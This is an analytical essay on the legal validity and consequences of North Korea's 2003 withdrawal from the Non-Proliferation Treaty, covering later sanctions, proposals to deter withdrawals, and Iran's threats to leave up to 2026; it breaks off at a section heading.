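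The Council took eight weeks to meet on the matter. du Preez and Potter report that China and Russia objected to its involvement during several weeks of consultations among the permanent members. On 8 April China blocked a statement criticising North Korea, arguing that it would "complicate" diplomacy. The Council met behind closed doors the next day, and its president told reporters that members had "expressed their concern" and would follow developments. The treaty's three-month notice period ended on 10 April.

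The Council had passed a resolution in 1993 but did not in 2003, when it was bitterly divided over the war in Iraq and North Korea had announced that it would treat sanctions as a declaration of war. Pakistan, which had never joined the NPT and was the suspected source of North Korea's centrifuges, was on the Council that year. The United States helped get the matter onto the agenda before the notice ran out but did not press for action. Bunn and Rhinelander put most of the blame on China, which would not let the Council require North Korea even to keep complying with the treaty while members considered its reasons for leaving. China preferred negotiations and began hosting them that April. In late June a permanent member was again trying to bring the issue to the Council, according to a letter from North Korea's foreign minister in KCNA's *DPRK FM sends letter to president of UNSC* (2003).

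### One day's notice or three months

North Korea argued that it needed to give only one more day's notice in 2003 because it had suspended its 1993 withdrawal one day before the withdrawal was due to take effect. It said it would be out of the treaty on 11 January.

George Bunn and Roland Timerbaev, who helped negotiate the NPT for the United States and the Soviet Union, point out a problem with relying on the 1993 notice in *The Right to Withdraw from the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT)* (2005). A notice of withdrawal has to state the events that prompted it, and the 1993 notice cited the Team Spirit military exercise and the alleged bias of the IAEA's inspectors. If North Korea was completing that withdrawal in 2003, its reasons were ten years old. If it was leaving because of the "axis of evil" speech and the threat of a pre-emptive strike, it had new reasons and owed the other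 parties a new notice.

North Korea's conduct between 1993 and 2003 also counts against its claim that it had only paused its withdrawal. It promised in the Agreed Framework to remain a party to the NPT, and it received oil under that deal for years. The Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties lets a state revoke a notice of withdrawal before it takes effect but has no provision for pausing one. Allowing an indefinite pause would make the notice period almost useless, because any government could serve all but one day of it when nobody was much concerned and keep the option of leaving overnight for as long as it liked.

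The short notice did not necessarily keep North Korea in the treaty. Kirgis (2003), an American law professor, observes in *North Korea's Withdrawal from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty* that Article X words the three months' notice as a promise, not a condition of a valid exit. On that reading, North Korea might have left the treaty at once but owed reparation to any state that could show harm from the lack of warning. Kirgis also considers it arguable, but not certain, that the withdrawal took effect only after three months. ElBaradei took the three-month view on the day of the announcement.

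Whether North Korea's January 2003 letter counted as a new notice of withdrawal matters only for the period from January to April 2003. The letter reached the president of the Security Council on 10 January, and he circulated it to the other members, according to UN News' *Security Council notified of DPR of Korea's withdrawal from nuclear arms accord* (2003). North Korea also wrote to the other parties to the treaty. If the letter counted as a new notice, the notice period ended on 10 April. Du Preez and Potter wrote that month that the withdrawal was generally expected to take effect on that date.

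Three months would not have been long enough to protect the fuel rods in any case. At the rate Albright and Higgins estimated, the reprocessing plant could have separated enough plutonium for about three bombs in that time. The notice period could have prevented this only if inspectors had stayed or the Security Council had been willing to act. North Korea had disabled the cameras at the pond nineteen days before it announced its withdrawal.

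### Who judges the "extraordinary events"

A party may leave the NPT "if it decides" that extraordinary events related to the treaty's subject have jeopardized its supreme interests. Kirgis reads these words literally, so what matters is whether North Korea decided that its supreme interests were in jeopardy, not whether the United States really intended to attack it. Customary law may require a state to decide in good faith, but the NPT does not appoint anyone to check.

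Bunn and Timerbaev think the right is narrower than that because of the clause's history. Its wording goes back to 1963, when American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow to draft a ban on nuclear tests above ground. The American and British draft listed specific grounds for leaving, such as a violation by another party or a test by a country outside the treaty, and would have let a party that wanted to leave call a conference of all the parties to assess the situation. The Americans wanted a withdrawal clause partly because China was expected to test a bomb soon, so senators might refuse to ratify a treaty without one.

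The Soviet foreign minister, Andrei Gromyko, objected to the list. He held that any state could withdraw from a treaty that had come to threaten its supreme interests, and he did not want the text to allude to China. The negotiators settled on "extraordinary events" and dropped the conference.

When American and Soviet diplomats reused the clause for the NPT, they added requirements that a departing state notify the Security Council as well as the other parties and state the events behind its decision. In February 1968 Brazil asked why the Council should take part in "the mechanism of withdrawal from any treaty". The American delegate answered that the Council ought to discuss a situation that could affect international peace. The Soviet delegate said that the parties should hear the reasons from the departing state itself, and that knowing those reasons would help the Council do its work.

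Bunn and Timerbaev conclude from this that the negotiators wanted to discourage withdrawals, and that the Council may delay or forbid one that threatens the peace. The first conclusion is well supported. The second is probably right too, but that power comes from the UN Charter, which lets the Council act against any threat to the peace. Article X adds a requirement that the withdrawing state give notice and explain its reasons. Neither delegate told Brazil that the Council would approve or reject those reasons, and the drafters had already dropped the one procedure that might have let the parties assess them together.

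Bunn and Timerbaev also quote Egypt, which said in March 1966, according to their footnote, that withdrawal should not be a matter of "absolute discretionary power". The two powers had not yet agreed on the clause, so the remark is evidence of what Egypt wanted rather than of how governments understood the final text. The United States later moved towards Gromyko's view. At the 2005 review conference its delegate called withdrawal a "sovereign right", which Bunn and Timerbaev consider inconsistent with what American negotiators had said in the 1960s.

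The Vienna Convention adds little to the dispute. It allows a state to leave a treaty as the treaty provides or with the consent of all the parties, and several parties objected to North Korea's exit. In 1997 North Korea had tried to leave the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights, which has no withdrawal clause. Bayefsky.com's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea* records the UN Secretary-General's view that it could not do so unless every other party agreed. North Korea did not need unanimous consent in 2003 because Article X of the Non-Proliferation Treaty provides for withdrawal.

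### Whether North Korea's reasons were good enough

If anyone other than North Korea can judge its reasons for withdrawing, the reasons it gave in 1993 look weak. The Team Spirit military exercise it cited was one of many, and took place after the United States had withdrawn its nuclear weapons from South Korea. North Korea also called the inspectors biased, which amounts to objecting that the IAEA was doing what the treaty required.

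The reasons of 2003 were better. The Pentagon review had named North Korea as a possible nuclear target, which a non-nuclear state could reasonably regard as an event related to the subject of the NPT. Bunn and Timerbaev reply that North Korea cannot rely on these reasons, because it claimed to be completing the notice of 1993. But they also argue that the dispute over one day's notice has lost its importance, because far more than three months had passed since January 2003. If the January letter counts as a notice for the purpose of timing, the reasons in it should count too. (Bunn and Rhinelander write that North Korea apparently felt no need to give reasons in 2003, but its statement gives several.)

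However, North Korea had helped to create the emergency it complained of. The crisis of 2002 began with its secret enrichment work, and the IAEA adopted its resolutions because North Korea refused to explain that work and removed the seals. A good-faith test would have to consider this, so North Korea's case is weaker than the Pentagon review alone would suggest.

### Leaving while in breach

The IAEA's board had found North Korea in non-compliance in April 1993, and the country was still in non-compliance when it withdrew. Article X does not limit the right of withdrawal to states that are in compliance. In 2004, Germany was still trying to get the parties to agree on such a limit.

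The more natural reading is that a state in breach of the treaty can leave. The drafters required notice and a statement of reasons for withdrawal, and they could have required compliance too. One could argue that this requirement is implied, because a state should not profit from its own violation. Keeping a violator bound would also preserve the IAEA's legal claim to inspect, but the agency had that claim from 1993 to 2002 and could not enforce it.

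Under the Vienna Convention, withdrawing from a treaty ends a state's future obligations but not its responsibility for past conduct. North Korea therefore remained responsible for its incomplete declaration of 1992, for refusing the special inspection and for removing the seals. These breaches are hard to prove, and responsibility for them is hard to enforce. The comprehensive safeguards agreement ended with North Korea's membership in the NPT, so the IAEA lost its right to collect evidence about them.

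Bunn and Rhinelander note that the Security Council's power to deal with threats to the peace did not expire with the three-month notice period. The Council could have ordered North Korea to readmit inspectors at any time, if no permanent member vetoed the order.

### Out, out later, or still bound

| Position | Argument for it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Out on 11 January 2003 | Only one day of the 1993 notice remained | North Korea had since promised to remain a party, and it gave new reasons |
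| Out on 10 April 2003 | The January letter served as a new three-month notice | North Korea never called it one |
| Still bound | The reasons were inadequate, or a state in breach cannot leave | Article X leaves the decision to the departing state and does not require compliance |

The April date fits the treaty's text best. The letter's contents matter more than what North Korea called it, and it contained everything that Article X requires. North Korea sent it to the right recipients and did not change its mind over the next three months.

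The view that North Korea is still bound has had some official encouragement. In 2005 the G8 governments urged North Korea to "return to full compliance with the NPT", which Bunn and Timerbaev read as implying that it was still a member. The IAEA's *Democratic People's Republic of Korea*, a fact sheet updated in 2026, gives the date the 1992 safeguards agreement took effect but no end date, though this may only reflect the agency's reluctance to enter one.

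### The nameplate

The parties met in Geneva on 28 April 2003, eighteen days after the three-month notice period ended, to prepare for the next review conference. The organisers had to decide whether to put out a nameplate for North Korea. The Acronym Institute explained at the time that displaying it as usual would have suggested that the withdrawal was in doubt, while removing it would have meant accepting the withdrawal.

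According to the NPT Preparatory Committee's *Report of the Preparatory Committee on its second session* (2003), the chairman, László Molnár of Hungary, told the delegates that his consultations had revealed "diverging views" on North Korea's status and that a debate would harm the meeting. He said he would not open one and would keep North Korea's nameplate "temporarily, in his custody". The secretariat held it in the conference room. The committee took note, and chairs of later meetings continued the practice.

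Kucia reports in *NPT Meeting Confronts New Nuclear Threats* that the Security Council had given Molnár no guidance and that the treaty's three depositaries (Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, which keep its official records) disagreed about what to do. The parties were also divided, and Molnár told Kucia that the issue could have driven the meeting into "a procedural quagmire". The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) called the parties' acceptance of the arrangement a "soft" reaction to one of the most significant challenges to the treaty.

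The other parties to the NPT left North Korea's status undecided, but settling it either way would have created problems. Declaring that North Korea had left would have conceded that a state could violate the treaty and then escape its obligations by withdrawing. If the parties had instead declared it still a member, they would have had to respond to a member openly building nuclear weapons or admit that they could not. Because they usually decide by consensus, a few governments were enough to block either declaration.

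North Korea's unclear status affects how the treaty's parties are counted. The Arms Control Association's *The Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty (NPT) at a Glance* gives the number as "190 (191 with North Korea)". Hiroshima for Peace's *Nuclear Non-Proliferation* includes North Korea among 191 parties but notes that the parties have not agreed on its official status. The United Nations still counted 191 in May 2026.

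The review conference that ended that month did not settle the matter either. Early drafts of its final document mentioned North Korea, but the last one did not. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the paragraph on North Korea's weapons programme was dropped, apparently because of Russian objections. South Korea's delegate regretted that the text could not include "even a simple message" on the subject, according to the United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026). The conference adopted no final document anyway, because of a dispute over Iran.

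On 6 May 2026, during the conference, North Korea's ambassador to the United Nations, Kim Song, declared that his country would not be bound by the NPT "under any circumstances whatsoever" (Blackburn (2026), in *North Korea not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty, UN envoy says*). He added that its constitution enshrined its status as a nuclear-armed state. He also said that North Korea had gained access to nuclear weapons "through the legal route", as carried by Bernama, Malaysia's news agency. He called pressure on North Korea to fulfil treaty obligations a violation of the treaty's spirit (dpa, *North Korea says it is not bound by nuclear non-proliferation treaty*).

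The "legal route" presumably means withdrawing from the treaty first and arming afterwards. Even if the withdrawal was valid, this describes only the last part of what North Korea did. It had hidden plutonium from inspectors before 1993 and was secretly pursuing enrichment before 2003, both while it was a party to the treaty.

### The American exit from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty

The United States had used a similar clause before North Korea did, to leave the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty of 1972. That treaty limited American and Soviet defences against long-range missiles, and let a party leave if extraordinary events jeopardized its supreme interests. The United States gave the required six months' notice in December 2001 and left in June 2002.

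The two cases differ in the order of events. The United States wanted a missile defence system that the ABM Treaty prohibited, and it withdrew so that it could build one without breaking the treaty. Ahlström emphasises in *Withdrawal from arms control treaties* that North Korea invoked its clause after violating its obligations. Bunn and Timerbaev add that the ABM Treaty had only two parties and that its clause did not require notice to the Security Council. They also suggest that the United States gave Russia a new treaty on nuclear warheads in return, signed in Moscow in 2002.

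Despite these differences, Ahlström finds the stated reasons unpersuasive in both cases and notes that neither country suffered for leaving. He worries that this may make other states more willing to leave. The American case is more troubling in one respect, because there was no violation to punish. A state that obeys a treaty, gives full notice and then does what the treaty prohibited has used the withdrawal clause as its drafters intended, so rules against violators would not affect it.

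### What a departing state could keep

Article X required nothing of North Korea beyond the decision, the notice and the explanation. It did not require a final inspection. It also did not require North Korea to return, dismantle or seal anything, or to keep its plants under safeguards after it left.

Bunn and Timerbaev argue that North Korea should not have been free to use its nuclear plants for weapons after leaving the NPT, because a state that joins the treaty represents to the world that its plants are for peaceful use. They also point to the treaty's export rule, which allows states to supply nuclear equipment to non-nuclear-weapon states only if the resulting material is under safeguards. It would be odd if a buyer could cancel that condition by withdrawing. This is a strong argument about fairness, but they present it as a position for the Security Council and the IAEA to adopt,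 not as a duty that already bound North Korea.

North Korea had built most of its programme itself, so a duty to return foreign equipment would have made little difference. Bunn and Rhinelander find it unclear what the country would have had to give up under such a duty. A broader rule, covering everything a state had made or built as a member, would have included the reprocessing plant and nearly all the plutonium in the 8,000 rods. It might not have included the reactor that made the plutonium, which first ran four months before North Korea joined.

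## The arsenal and the attempts to deter further withdrawals, 2003 to 2026

The 8,000 fuel rods were the most dangerous thing North Korea had when it left the treaty, and it apparently began reprocessing them before the notice period ended. In January 2004 it showed the empty storage pond to Siegfried Hecker, a former director of the American weapons laboratory at Los Alamos. His hosts said they had reprocessed all the rods in a single campaign from mid-January to the end of June 2003. If so, they had separated about half the plutonium by 10 April, the most plausible date for the withdrawal to take effect. They also handed him a jar of what they said was plutonium metal. It was heavy and slightly warm, as plutonium should be, but he could not tell when it had been made.

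A campaign of five and a half months is close to the four or five months that Albright and Higgins' figures imply. The rods held enough plutonium for five or six bombs at 5 kg each. North Korea also restarted the 5 MWe reactor in February 2003 and unloaded it in the spring of 2005. If the reactor produced 6 kg of plutonium a year, that fuel could have held another 13 kg.

In February 2005, two years after declaring that it had no intention of making nuclear weapons, North Korea announced that it had made them. That September, in talks with China, Japan, Russia, South Korea and the United States, it promised to give them up and return to the NPT at an early date. Disagreements over the promise began almost at once, partly because North Korea wanted a light-water reactor first. On 9 October 2006 it tested a nuclear bomb. It had told China to expect a yield of about four kilotons, but the actual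 yield was less than one, compared with about twenty at Nagasaki, so the device probably worked badly.

### Inspectors return and leave again

The talks continued after the test. Under a deal of February 2007, North Korea shut down Yongbyon again, and IAEA inspectors returned that July to monitor the shutdown. North Korea began disabling equipment and in June 2008 blew up the reactor's cooling tower. The talks then stalled over verification, including whether inspectors could take samples, which North Korea had resisted since the glove-box wipes of 1992.

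In April 2009, after the Security Council condemned its rocket launch, North Korea left the talks and expelled the inspectors. It tested a second bomb the next month and reprocessed the spent fuel the reactor had produced since 2005. ABC News' *North Korea is expanding its original uranium enrichment facility* (2026) reports that the IAEA has had no access to the country since and relies on satellite images and published information.

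North Korea invited the inspectors in 2007 under a political agreement, and they could stay only as long as it wanted the agreement to continue. The treaty would have given them a legal claim to stay, though North Korea had disregarded that claim in December 2002.

### The centrifuge hall of 2010

In November 2010 Hecker returned to Yongbyon and saw a hall with what his hosts said were 2,000 centrifuges, already enriching uranium for reactor fuel. He estimated that if the operators rearranged the plant, it could make up to 40 kg of highly enriched uranium a year, enough for one or two bombs.

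The hall was inside the old fuel plant, where inspectors had been working until April 2009. His hosts said construction had started that month. Getting 2,000 centrifuges running in a year and a half takes a good deal of earlier practice, so North Korea had almost certainly built and operated some at another site first.

Hecker also saw the foundations of a small light-water reactor that North Korea was building for itself. The IAEA saw signs that it was running in late 2023, fifty-six years after North Korea first asked the Soviet Union for a power station.

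Enrichment has since become the larger part of the programme. South Korea's unification minister, Chung Dong-young, said in 2025 that North Korea had four enrichment plants and ran them every day. On 18 November 2026 the head of the IAEA, Rafael Grossi, told its board that North Korea had been building another extension to the original Yongbyon plant since mid-September. The exterior of the extension was complete by late October. ABC News reports that North Korea has taken steps to expand its enrichment capacity since its talks with President Trump collapsed in 2019.

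### What North Korea had in 2003 and what it built later

| Asset | Condition in January 2003 | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 8,000 used fuel rods | Intact, with the plutonium still inside | Reprocessed by mid-2003, according to North Korea |
| 5 MWe reactor | Idle since 1994 but in working order | Restarted in February 2003, with long pauses since |
| Reprocessing plant | In working order | Several campaigns from 2003 on |
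| 50 and 200 MWe reactors | Unfinished | Never finished |
| Centrifuges | Purchases and probably some machines, but no confirmed plant | A working hall by 2010, four plants by 2025 |
| Nuclear tests | None | Six between 2006 and 2017 |

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute estimated in its 2025 yearbook that North Korea had assembled about 50 warheads and had enough material for up to 40 more. Nobody outside the country has counted the warheads, so analysts estimate the number from how much plutonium and uranium the plants could have made. If they have missed an enrichment plant, the estimate is too low.

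South Korea's defence ministry put the plutonium stock at about 70 kg in its white paper for 2022:

70 kg ÷ 5 kg per bomb = 14 bombs

The other 75 or so of the 90 possible warheads must therefore depend mainly on enriched uranium, though the division is approximate because some designs use both metals. North Korea's pre-2003 plutonium consisted of 25 to 30 kg in the rods, plus the 7 to 14 kg that Albright thought it might have unloaded in 1989. That is enough for six to eight bombs, less than a tenth of the possible total.

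So North Korea built most of its arsenal after it withdrew. But the early plutonium let it test a bomb within four years of leaving, while a state starting with nothing would first have had to build a reactor or an enrichment plant. North Korea also left with a reactor and a reprocessing plant that could keep making plutonium. The centrifuge programme is harder to assign to either period, because it began while North Korea was a party to the treaty and grew large only afterwards. It was never under safeguards, so the treaty neither permitted nor protected it.

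### Sanctions

Pierre Goldschmidt ran the IAEA's safeguards department when North Korea left the treaty. In *Nuclear Nonproliferation: Six Lessons Not Yet Learned* (2018), he points out that thirteen years passed between the agency's first report of non-compliance and the Security Council's first binding measures against North Korea. The Council had condemned North Korean missile launches in July 2006, but it adopted those measures five days after the first nuclear test. It added more after each later test.

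| Test | Approximate yield | Main measures that followed |
|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | Under 1 kiloton | Embargo on major arms and luxury goods, asset freezes, travel bans |
| May 2009 | A few kilotons | Wider arms embargo, searches of suspect cargo |
| February 2013 | Around 10 kilotons | Financial restrictions |
| January 2016 | Around 10 kilotons | Limits on coal and iron exports, searches of all cargo |
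| September 2016 | 10 to 25 kilotons | Cap on coal exports |
| September 2017 | Over 100 kilotons | Ban on textile exports, cap on oil imports |

Goldschmidt calls the first sanctions "much too mild" and much too late, and mainly blames China. The Chinese government feared that harsh sanctions would bring down the North Korean state, send hundreds of thousands of refugees over the border and leave a unified Korea allied to the United States, which has more than 25,000 troops in the South. Goldschmidt considers these fears legitimate but holds China's policy largely responsible for the arsenal.

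Sanctions had an effect once China agreed to real restrictions. According to South Korea's trade promotion agency, North Korea's exports fell from about $2.8 billion in 2016 to about $240 million in 2018. At a summit in Hanoi in February 2019, Kim Jong Un offered to dismantle the Yongbyon plants if the United States agreed to lift the main sanctions of 2016 and 2017. Trump refused, partly because North Korea would have kept its enrichment plants elsewhere.

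By 2019 North Korea had a tested arsenal, and other governments could offer sanctions relief in exchange for part of it. In 2003 they might have been bargaining for fuel rods instead. Enforcement of the sanctions has also weakened. In May 2022 China and Russia vetoed new sanctions, and in March 2024 Russia vetoed the renewal of the UN panel that monitored the existing ones.

Christopher Ford, US assistant secretary of state for non-proliferation until January 2021, writes in *What Like-Minded States Can do to Deter Withdrawal from the NPT* (2021) that the sanctions punished North Korea more for developing and testing weapons than for leaving the treaty. It faced very few consequences between its withdrawal and its first test. A government that wanted only the legal freedom to build a bomb, and had no plan to test one, might therefore find North Korea's case encouraging.

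### What governments and experts proposed

Most of the proposals date from the first years after the withdrawal. France and Germany submitted ideas in 2004, and the European Union followed in 2005. The United States presented its own list at that year's review conference, and *No Easy Out* (Cirincione, 2005) excerpts and endorses that list.

The mildest American proposal was that a state should remain accountable after leaving for any violation it had committed as a party. The next was that other countries should stop nuclear assistance to a state that left in order to pursue weapons or uninspected nuclear work, and that notice of withdrawal alone would be reason enough to suspend it. The United States also wanted exporters to write into their contracts a right to demand their equipment back or have it destroyed. It argued that this was not very new, since the IAEA's statute already lets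 the agency take back items it has provided for a project if the recipient breaks the safeguards rules.

The European proposal went further than the American right of return, because it covered plants that a withdrawing state had built itself. The parties would have affirmed that everything a state had developed for peaceful purposes, including material, equipment, technology and plants, must stay in peaceful use and under safeguards after the state left the treaty.

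Goldschmidt explains how such safeguards could work in law. He proposes that states sign an agreement of the older, item-specific kind, which stays in force after a state withdraws from the treaty, for every enrichment and reprocessing plant. It would cost nothing while the comprehensive agreement was in force and would take effect only if that agreement ended. States would have to sign before they received any sensitive technology. The main exporting countries' current rules rely partly on a state signing a fallback agreement after it has left the treaty, and Goldschmidt thinks it unrealistic to expect this of a government that has just expelled inspectors.

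He also proposes two standing resolutions, which the Security Council would adopt in advance without naming any country. One deals with withdrawal:

1. The Council decides now that any notice of withdrawal from the NPT is a threat to international peace, the finding it needs before it can impose sanctions.
2. When a notice arrives, the Council meets immediately to choose sanctions that will start on the day the withdrawal takes effect.
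3. The five permanent members declare that none of them intends to veto such sanctions alone.

The declaration in the third step would not be binding, so every permanent member would keep its veto. Goldschmidt hopes it would make a veto more awkward and sanctions more likely. Ford's *Deterring or Dissuading NPT Withdrawal* summarises a later paper in which Goldschmidt offers a narrower version that would apply only to states the IAEA had already found to have broken their safeguards agreements.

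The other standing resolution would apply long before a state withdrew from the treaty. If the IAEA reported a state to the Council for non-compliance and asked for help, the Council would automatically order that state to give inspectors wider access, suspend its fuel-making and sign item-specific safeguards agreements for all its nuclear plants. If the IAEA could not report within 60 days that the state was complying, the Council would meet to impose sanctions.

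### What the Security Council adopted in 2009

On 24 September 2009, at a meeting that President Obama chaired, the Security Council unanimously adopted Resolution 1887. The Council promised to address any notice of withdrawal without delay, and affirmed that a state remains responsible for violations it committed before leaving. It encouraged exporters to reserve a right to take back what they had supplied. It also urged them to require that safeguards continue on those items, and on any nuclear material made with them, after a customer's safeguards agreement ended.

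The Council used weak verbs because it was not exercising its power to bind states, so an exporter that ignored its advice on contracts would not break any rule. Goldschmidt also notes that the clause on continuing safeguards does not cover material, equipment or plants that a country has produced itself.

Ford found no other government action along any of these lines. International law already recognised the principle of continuing responsibility, but the resolution at least put it on record with the votes of China and Russia.

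### Why they went no further

Some governments may want to keep the option of leaving the treaty. Ford names Iran, Saudi Arabia and Turkey, whose leaders have all at least hinted at leaving or at wanting nuclear weapons.

Ford's main explanation is that China and Russia tolerate the spread of nuclear weapons when it troubles the United States and its allies more than it troubles them. He cites China's reported help to Pakistan with a bomb design in the early 1980s and its efforts to protect North Korea in the Security Council. But both countries voted for every round of sanctions in the table, and Ford expects that they would fiercely oppose a withdrawal by an American ally. That ought to give them a reason to support a standing rule, which China would surely want in place if Japan or South Korea gave notice. Ford's account explains well why China and Russia protect particular countries,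 but it does not fully explain why they have not taken up a rule that would apply to everyone.

The United States has a similar problem, for reasons Ford himself gives. He says it would be wrong to penalise every withdrawal, because the treaty lets states leave when their supreme interests are in danger, governments joined on those terms, and changing the terms afterwards would be unfair. He asks the reader to imagine that American alliances have collapsed and Russia or China is about to invade Estonia, Poland, South Korea or Japan. In his view, nobody could in good conscience tell such a country to give up its existence for the sake of non-proliferation.

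He cites the International Court of Justice, which he says "made clear" in 1996 that using nuclear weapons would be lawful if a state's survival were at stake. But the court said it could not definitively conclude whether such use would be lawful or unlawful. His argument does not depend on the court's opinion, though, since it rests on the purpose of Article X and on a moral judgement that many governments would share.

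Ford thinks justified withdrawals would be exceedingly rare, and that no country had yet made a serious claim to one. In his opinion, North Korea certainly did not qualify, because its conventional, chemical and biological threat to Seoul had been deterring an American invasion for decades. He would still penalise states that withdraw after cheating, or that withdraw to gain status, extract concessions or merely have the option of a bomb. But Article X lets each state judge its own emergency, and a rule with an exception for real emergencies needs somebody else to judge. Goldschmidt's broader resolution avoids this problem by treating every withdrawal notice as a threat to peace. It would therefore treat Ford's imaginary Estonia like North Korea, at least until the Security Council chose the sanctions.

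The non-aligned states, a large group of mostly developing countries, object on different grounds. They regard the NPT as an unequal treaty under which five states keep nuclear weapons and have not disarmed as they promised. They think making withdrawal harder would lock the other states more firmly into an unfair arrangement, and Ford reports that they resist even measures aimed only at violators. He calls their view flawed because countries without nuclear weapons benefit greatly when their neighbours have none either. He is right about the benefit, but the objection has some force against Goldschmidt's resolutions, because the Security Council's permanent members are the same five nuclear-weapon states and each could veto sanctions against its friends.

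Ford has given up on agreement at the UN for now and wants like-minded governments to act by themselves. They could announce in advance that they will respond together, pass laws that impose sanctions automatically when a violator leaves the treaty, and make return clauses a condition of nuclear trade. Ford also wants the United States to keep its alliances credible, so that no ally has a good reason to withdraw from the treaty. The sanctions would have done little in 2003, because the United States already had almost no trade with North Korea and the pressure that eventually hurt North Korea required China's participation.

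### Which remedies would have reached North Korea

North Korea's important plants were home-built, so the proposals differ greatly in what they would have covered.

| Remedy | What it would have covered in 2003 |
|---|---|
| Continued liability | The false declaration of 1992, the refused inspection, the broken seals and any enrichment for weapons |
| Return of supplied equipment | The Soviet research reactor and test assembly |
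| Continuing safeguards on supplied items (Resolution 1887) | The same Soviet equipment and any plutonium made with it |
| Continuing safeguards on all peaceful plants (EU proposal) | The 5 MWe reactor, the reprocessing plant and the fuel rods as well |
| Cut-off of nuclear supply | The two unfinished KEDO reactors |
| Standing resolution on withdrawal | The act of leaving, whatever North Korea owned |

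Requiring North Korea to return imported equipment would have achieved almost nothing. The Soviet reactor was too small to matter, and the secretly bought centrifuges came with no contract that a supplier would have wanted to enforce. KEDO cut off supply without any new rule, suspending construction of two large power reactors at the end of 2003 and cancelling the project in 2006. North Korea continued its weapons programme anyway.

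Continuing safeguards on every plant would have covered the right facilities, but North Korea's record gives reason to doubt that it would have let inspectors in. Its 1977 agreement on the Soviet reactor was the kind Goldschmidt recommends, but North Korea did not honour it after 2003 and faced no consequences. An agreement covering the reprocessing plant could not have put the seals back on the pond, but it would have made using the plant for weapons plainly illegal, and might have made it harder for China to describe the dispute as one between North Korea and the United States.

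The standing resolution on withdrawal would have forced the Council to discuss sanctions in January 2003 rather than April. But the permanent members would have promised only not to cast a veto alone, so China and Russia, which both objected to the Council's involvement in 2003, could have vetoed sanctions together without breaking the promise. The Council would also have had to frighten North Korea within weeks, because North Korea said it was already reprocessing the fuel rods.

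The resolution on non-compliance looks more useful, although it has less to do with withdrawal. The IAEA's board reported North Korea to the Security Council on 1 April 1993. Under Goldschmidt's rule the Council would have ordered wider access soon afterwards, and the 60 days would have run out that summer. Nearly all the known plutonium was then still inside the reactor. North Korea unloaded the fuel, and mixed up the evidence it contained, almost a year later. China might still have blocked sanctions, and North Korea might have carried out its threat to treat them as war. But other governments would have been trying to stop a programme that had at most a few kilograms of separated plutonium, while inspectors were still in the country.

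Goldschmidt finds the same pattern in Iran. Inspectors discovered a nearly finished pilot enrichment plant there in February 2003, but the Council did not pass a binding resolution until December 2006. By then, he writes, nobody could make Iran go back to where it had been in 2003.

None of the penalties for violators would apply to a state that kept the rules, gathered its nuclear material under inspection and then left the treaty. Only the European rule and Goldschmidt's broader measures would apply to it. Article II's ban on "manufacture" does not stop such a state from getting close to a weapon. Evans (2021), in *Going, Going, Gone?*, reports wide though not universal support for a narrow reading, in which the ban covers building a weapon or, at most, its key components. During the negotiations the Soviet Union proposed also banning "preparing to manufacture", but the American delegation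 rejected the proposal.

### Iran's threats to leave

Some Iranian officials were questioning their country's membership of the treaty before the 2015 nuclear deal. In April 2018 Iran warned President Trump that it might leave, and the next month the United States abandoned the deal and restored its sanctions. Iran repeated the threat several times in 2019, and in January 2020 it threatened to leave if the European parties to the deal took Iran to the Security Council. An Iranian withdrawal could be more dangerous than North Korea's, because Iran had made more progress with its nuclear material while still a party. When Israel and the United States bombed its nuclear sites in June 2025, Iran had about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. The IAEA could no longer verify the material after the attacks.

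Return clauses would not cover most of Iran's programme either. Russia supplied the power reactor at Bushehr and could ask for the fuel back, but Iran built its enrichment plants itself, with technology it had originally bought in secret.

The two countries attacked Iran again on 28 February 2026. According to Xinhua, on 18 June the United States and Iran signed a memorandum on ending the war, and the 60 days they had set aside to negotiate a final agreement ran out on 17 August without a clear result. In September, Iranian lawmakers gave parliament's presiding board a bill to leave the NPT, the state broadcaster Press TV reported in *Iranian lawmakers push for NPT withdrawal, submit bill to Parliament's Presiding Board* (2026). Its sponsor, Hossein Ali Haji Deligani, argued that after two rounds of attacks, membership brought Iran nothing but harm.

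According to the Egyptian news site Vetogate, another member of parliament, Ahmad Bakhshayesh Ardestani, who sits on its national security committee, said that Iran would not withdraw, on instructions from more senior officials. He warned that merely debating the subject could bring Iran new harm, and he thought a country should leave once it had a nuclear weapon. That would reverse the order Article X envisages and mean breaking the treaty before leaving it. His remarks also suggest that he sees the months after a notice of withdrawal as dangerous, which is the effect Goldschmidt's resolution is supposed to have. In Iran's case, the danger would come mainly from Israeli and American air strikes.

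The threats continued into the autumn. On 1 November Sputnik's *Iran Could Withdraw From NPT if Hostilities Resume* (2026) reported that Mohsen Rezaei, the secretary of the Supreme National Security Council, had said Iran could withdraw if it was attacked again. Two weeks later a senior member of parliament called withdrawal a "serious national demand", according to Press TV's *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026). But on 23 November the foreign ministry's spokesman, Esmail Baghaei, said that Iran was still a party and had made no decision. Sputnik's Chinese-language service, which carried his remarks, added that parliament was still considering the matter. Asked whether Iran needed Russian and Chinese consent to change its nuclear doctrine, Baghaei said that Iran consulted both countries but made its own decisions.

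Iran seems to be using the threat of withdrawal much as North Korea did between 1993 and 2002, offering to hold back in return for concessions. The American law professor Daniel Joyner thinks Iran could lawfully withdraw. In *What if Iran Withdraws from the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty?*, he reads Article X much as Kirgis does, with the departing state judging its own reasons in good faith. He wrote this well before the attacks, and thought even then that Iran's grounds were at least as good as those the United States gave for leaving the ABM Treaty. He also thought Iran might benefit from withdrawal, because other governments would lose their main legal argument against its programme.

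The attacks strengthen Iran's case for withdrawal. Two nuclear-armed countries have bombed its inspected nuclear plants, so it can plausibly cite extraordinary events related to the subject of the treaty. However, the IAEA's board had found Iran in non-compliance the day before the first attack in June 2025, which would place it among the violators whom Ford most wants to penalise. Several years before either round of attacks, Ford wrote that no country had a serious claim to be the justified exception. Iran would now make that claim, and many non-aligned governments would probably listen.

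### The 2026 review conference

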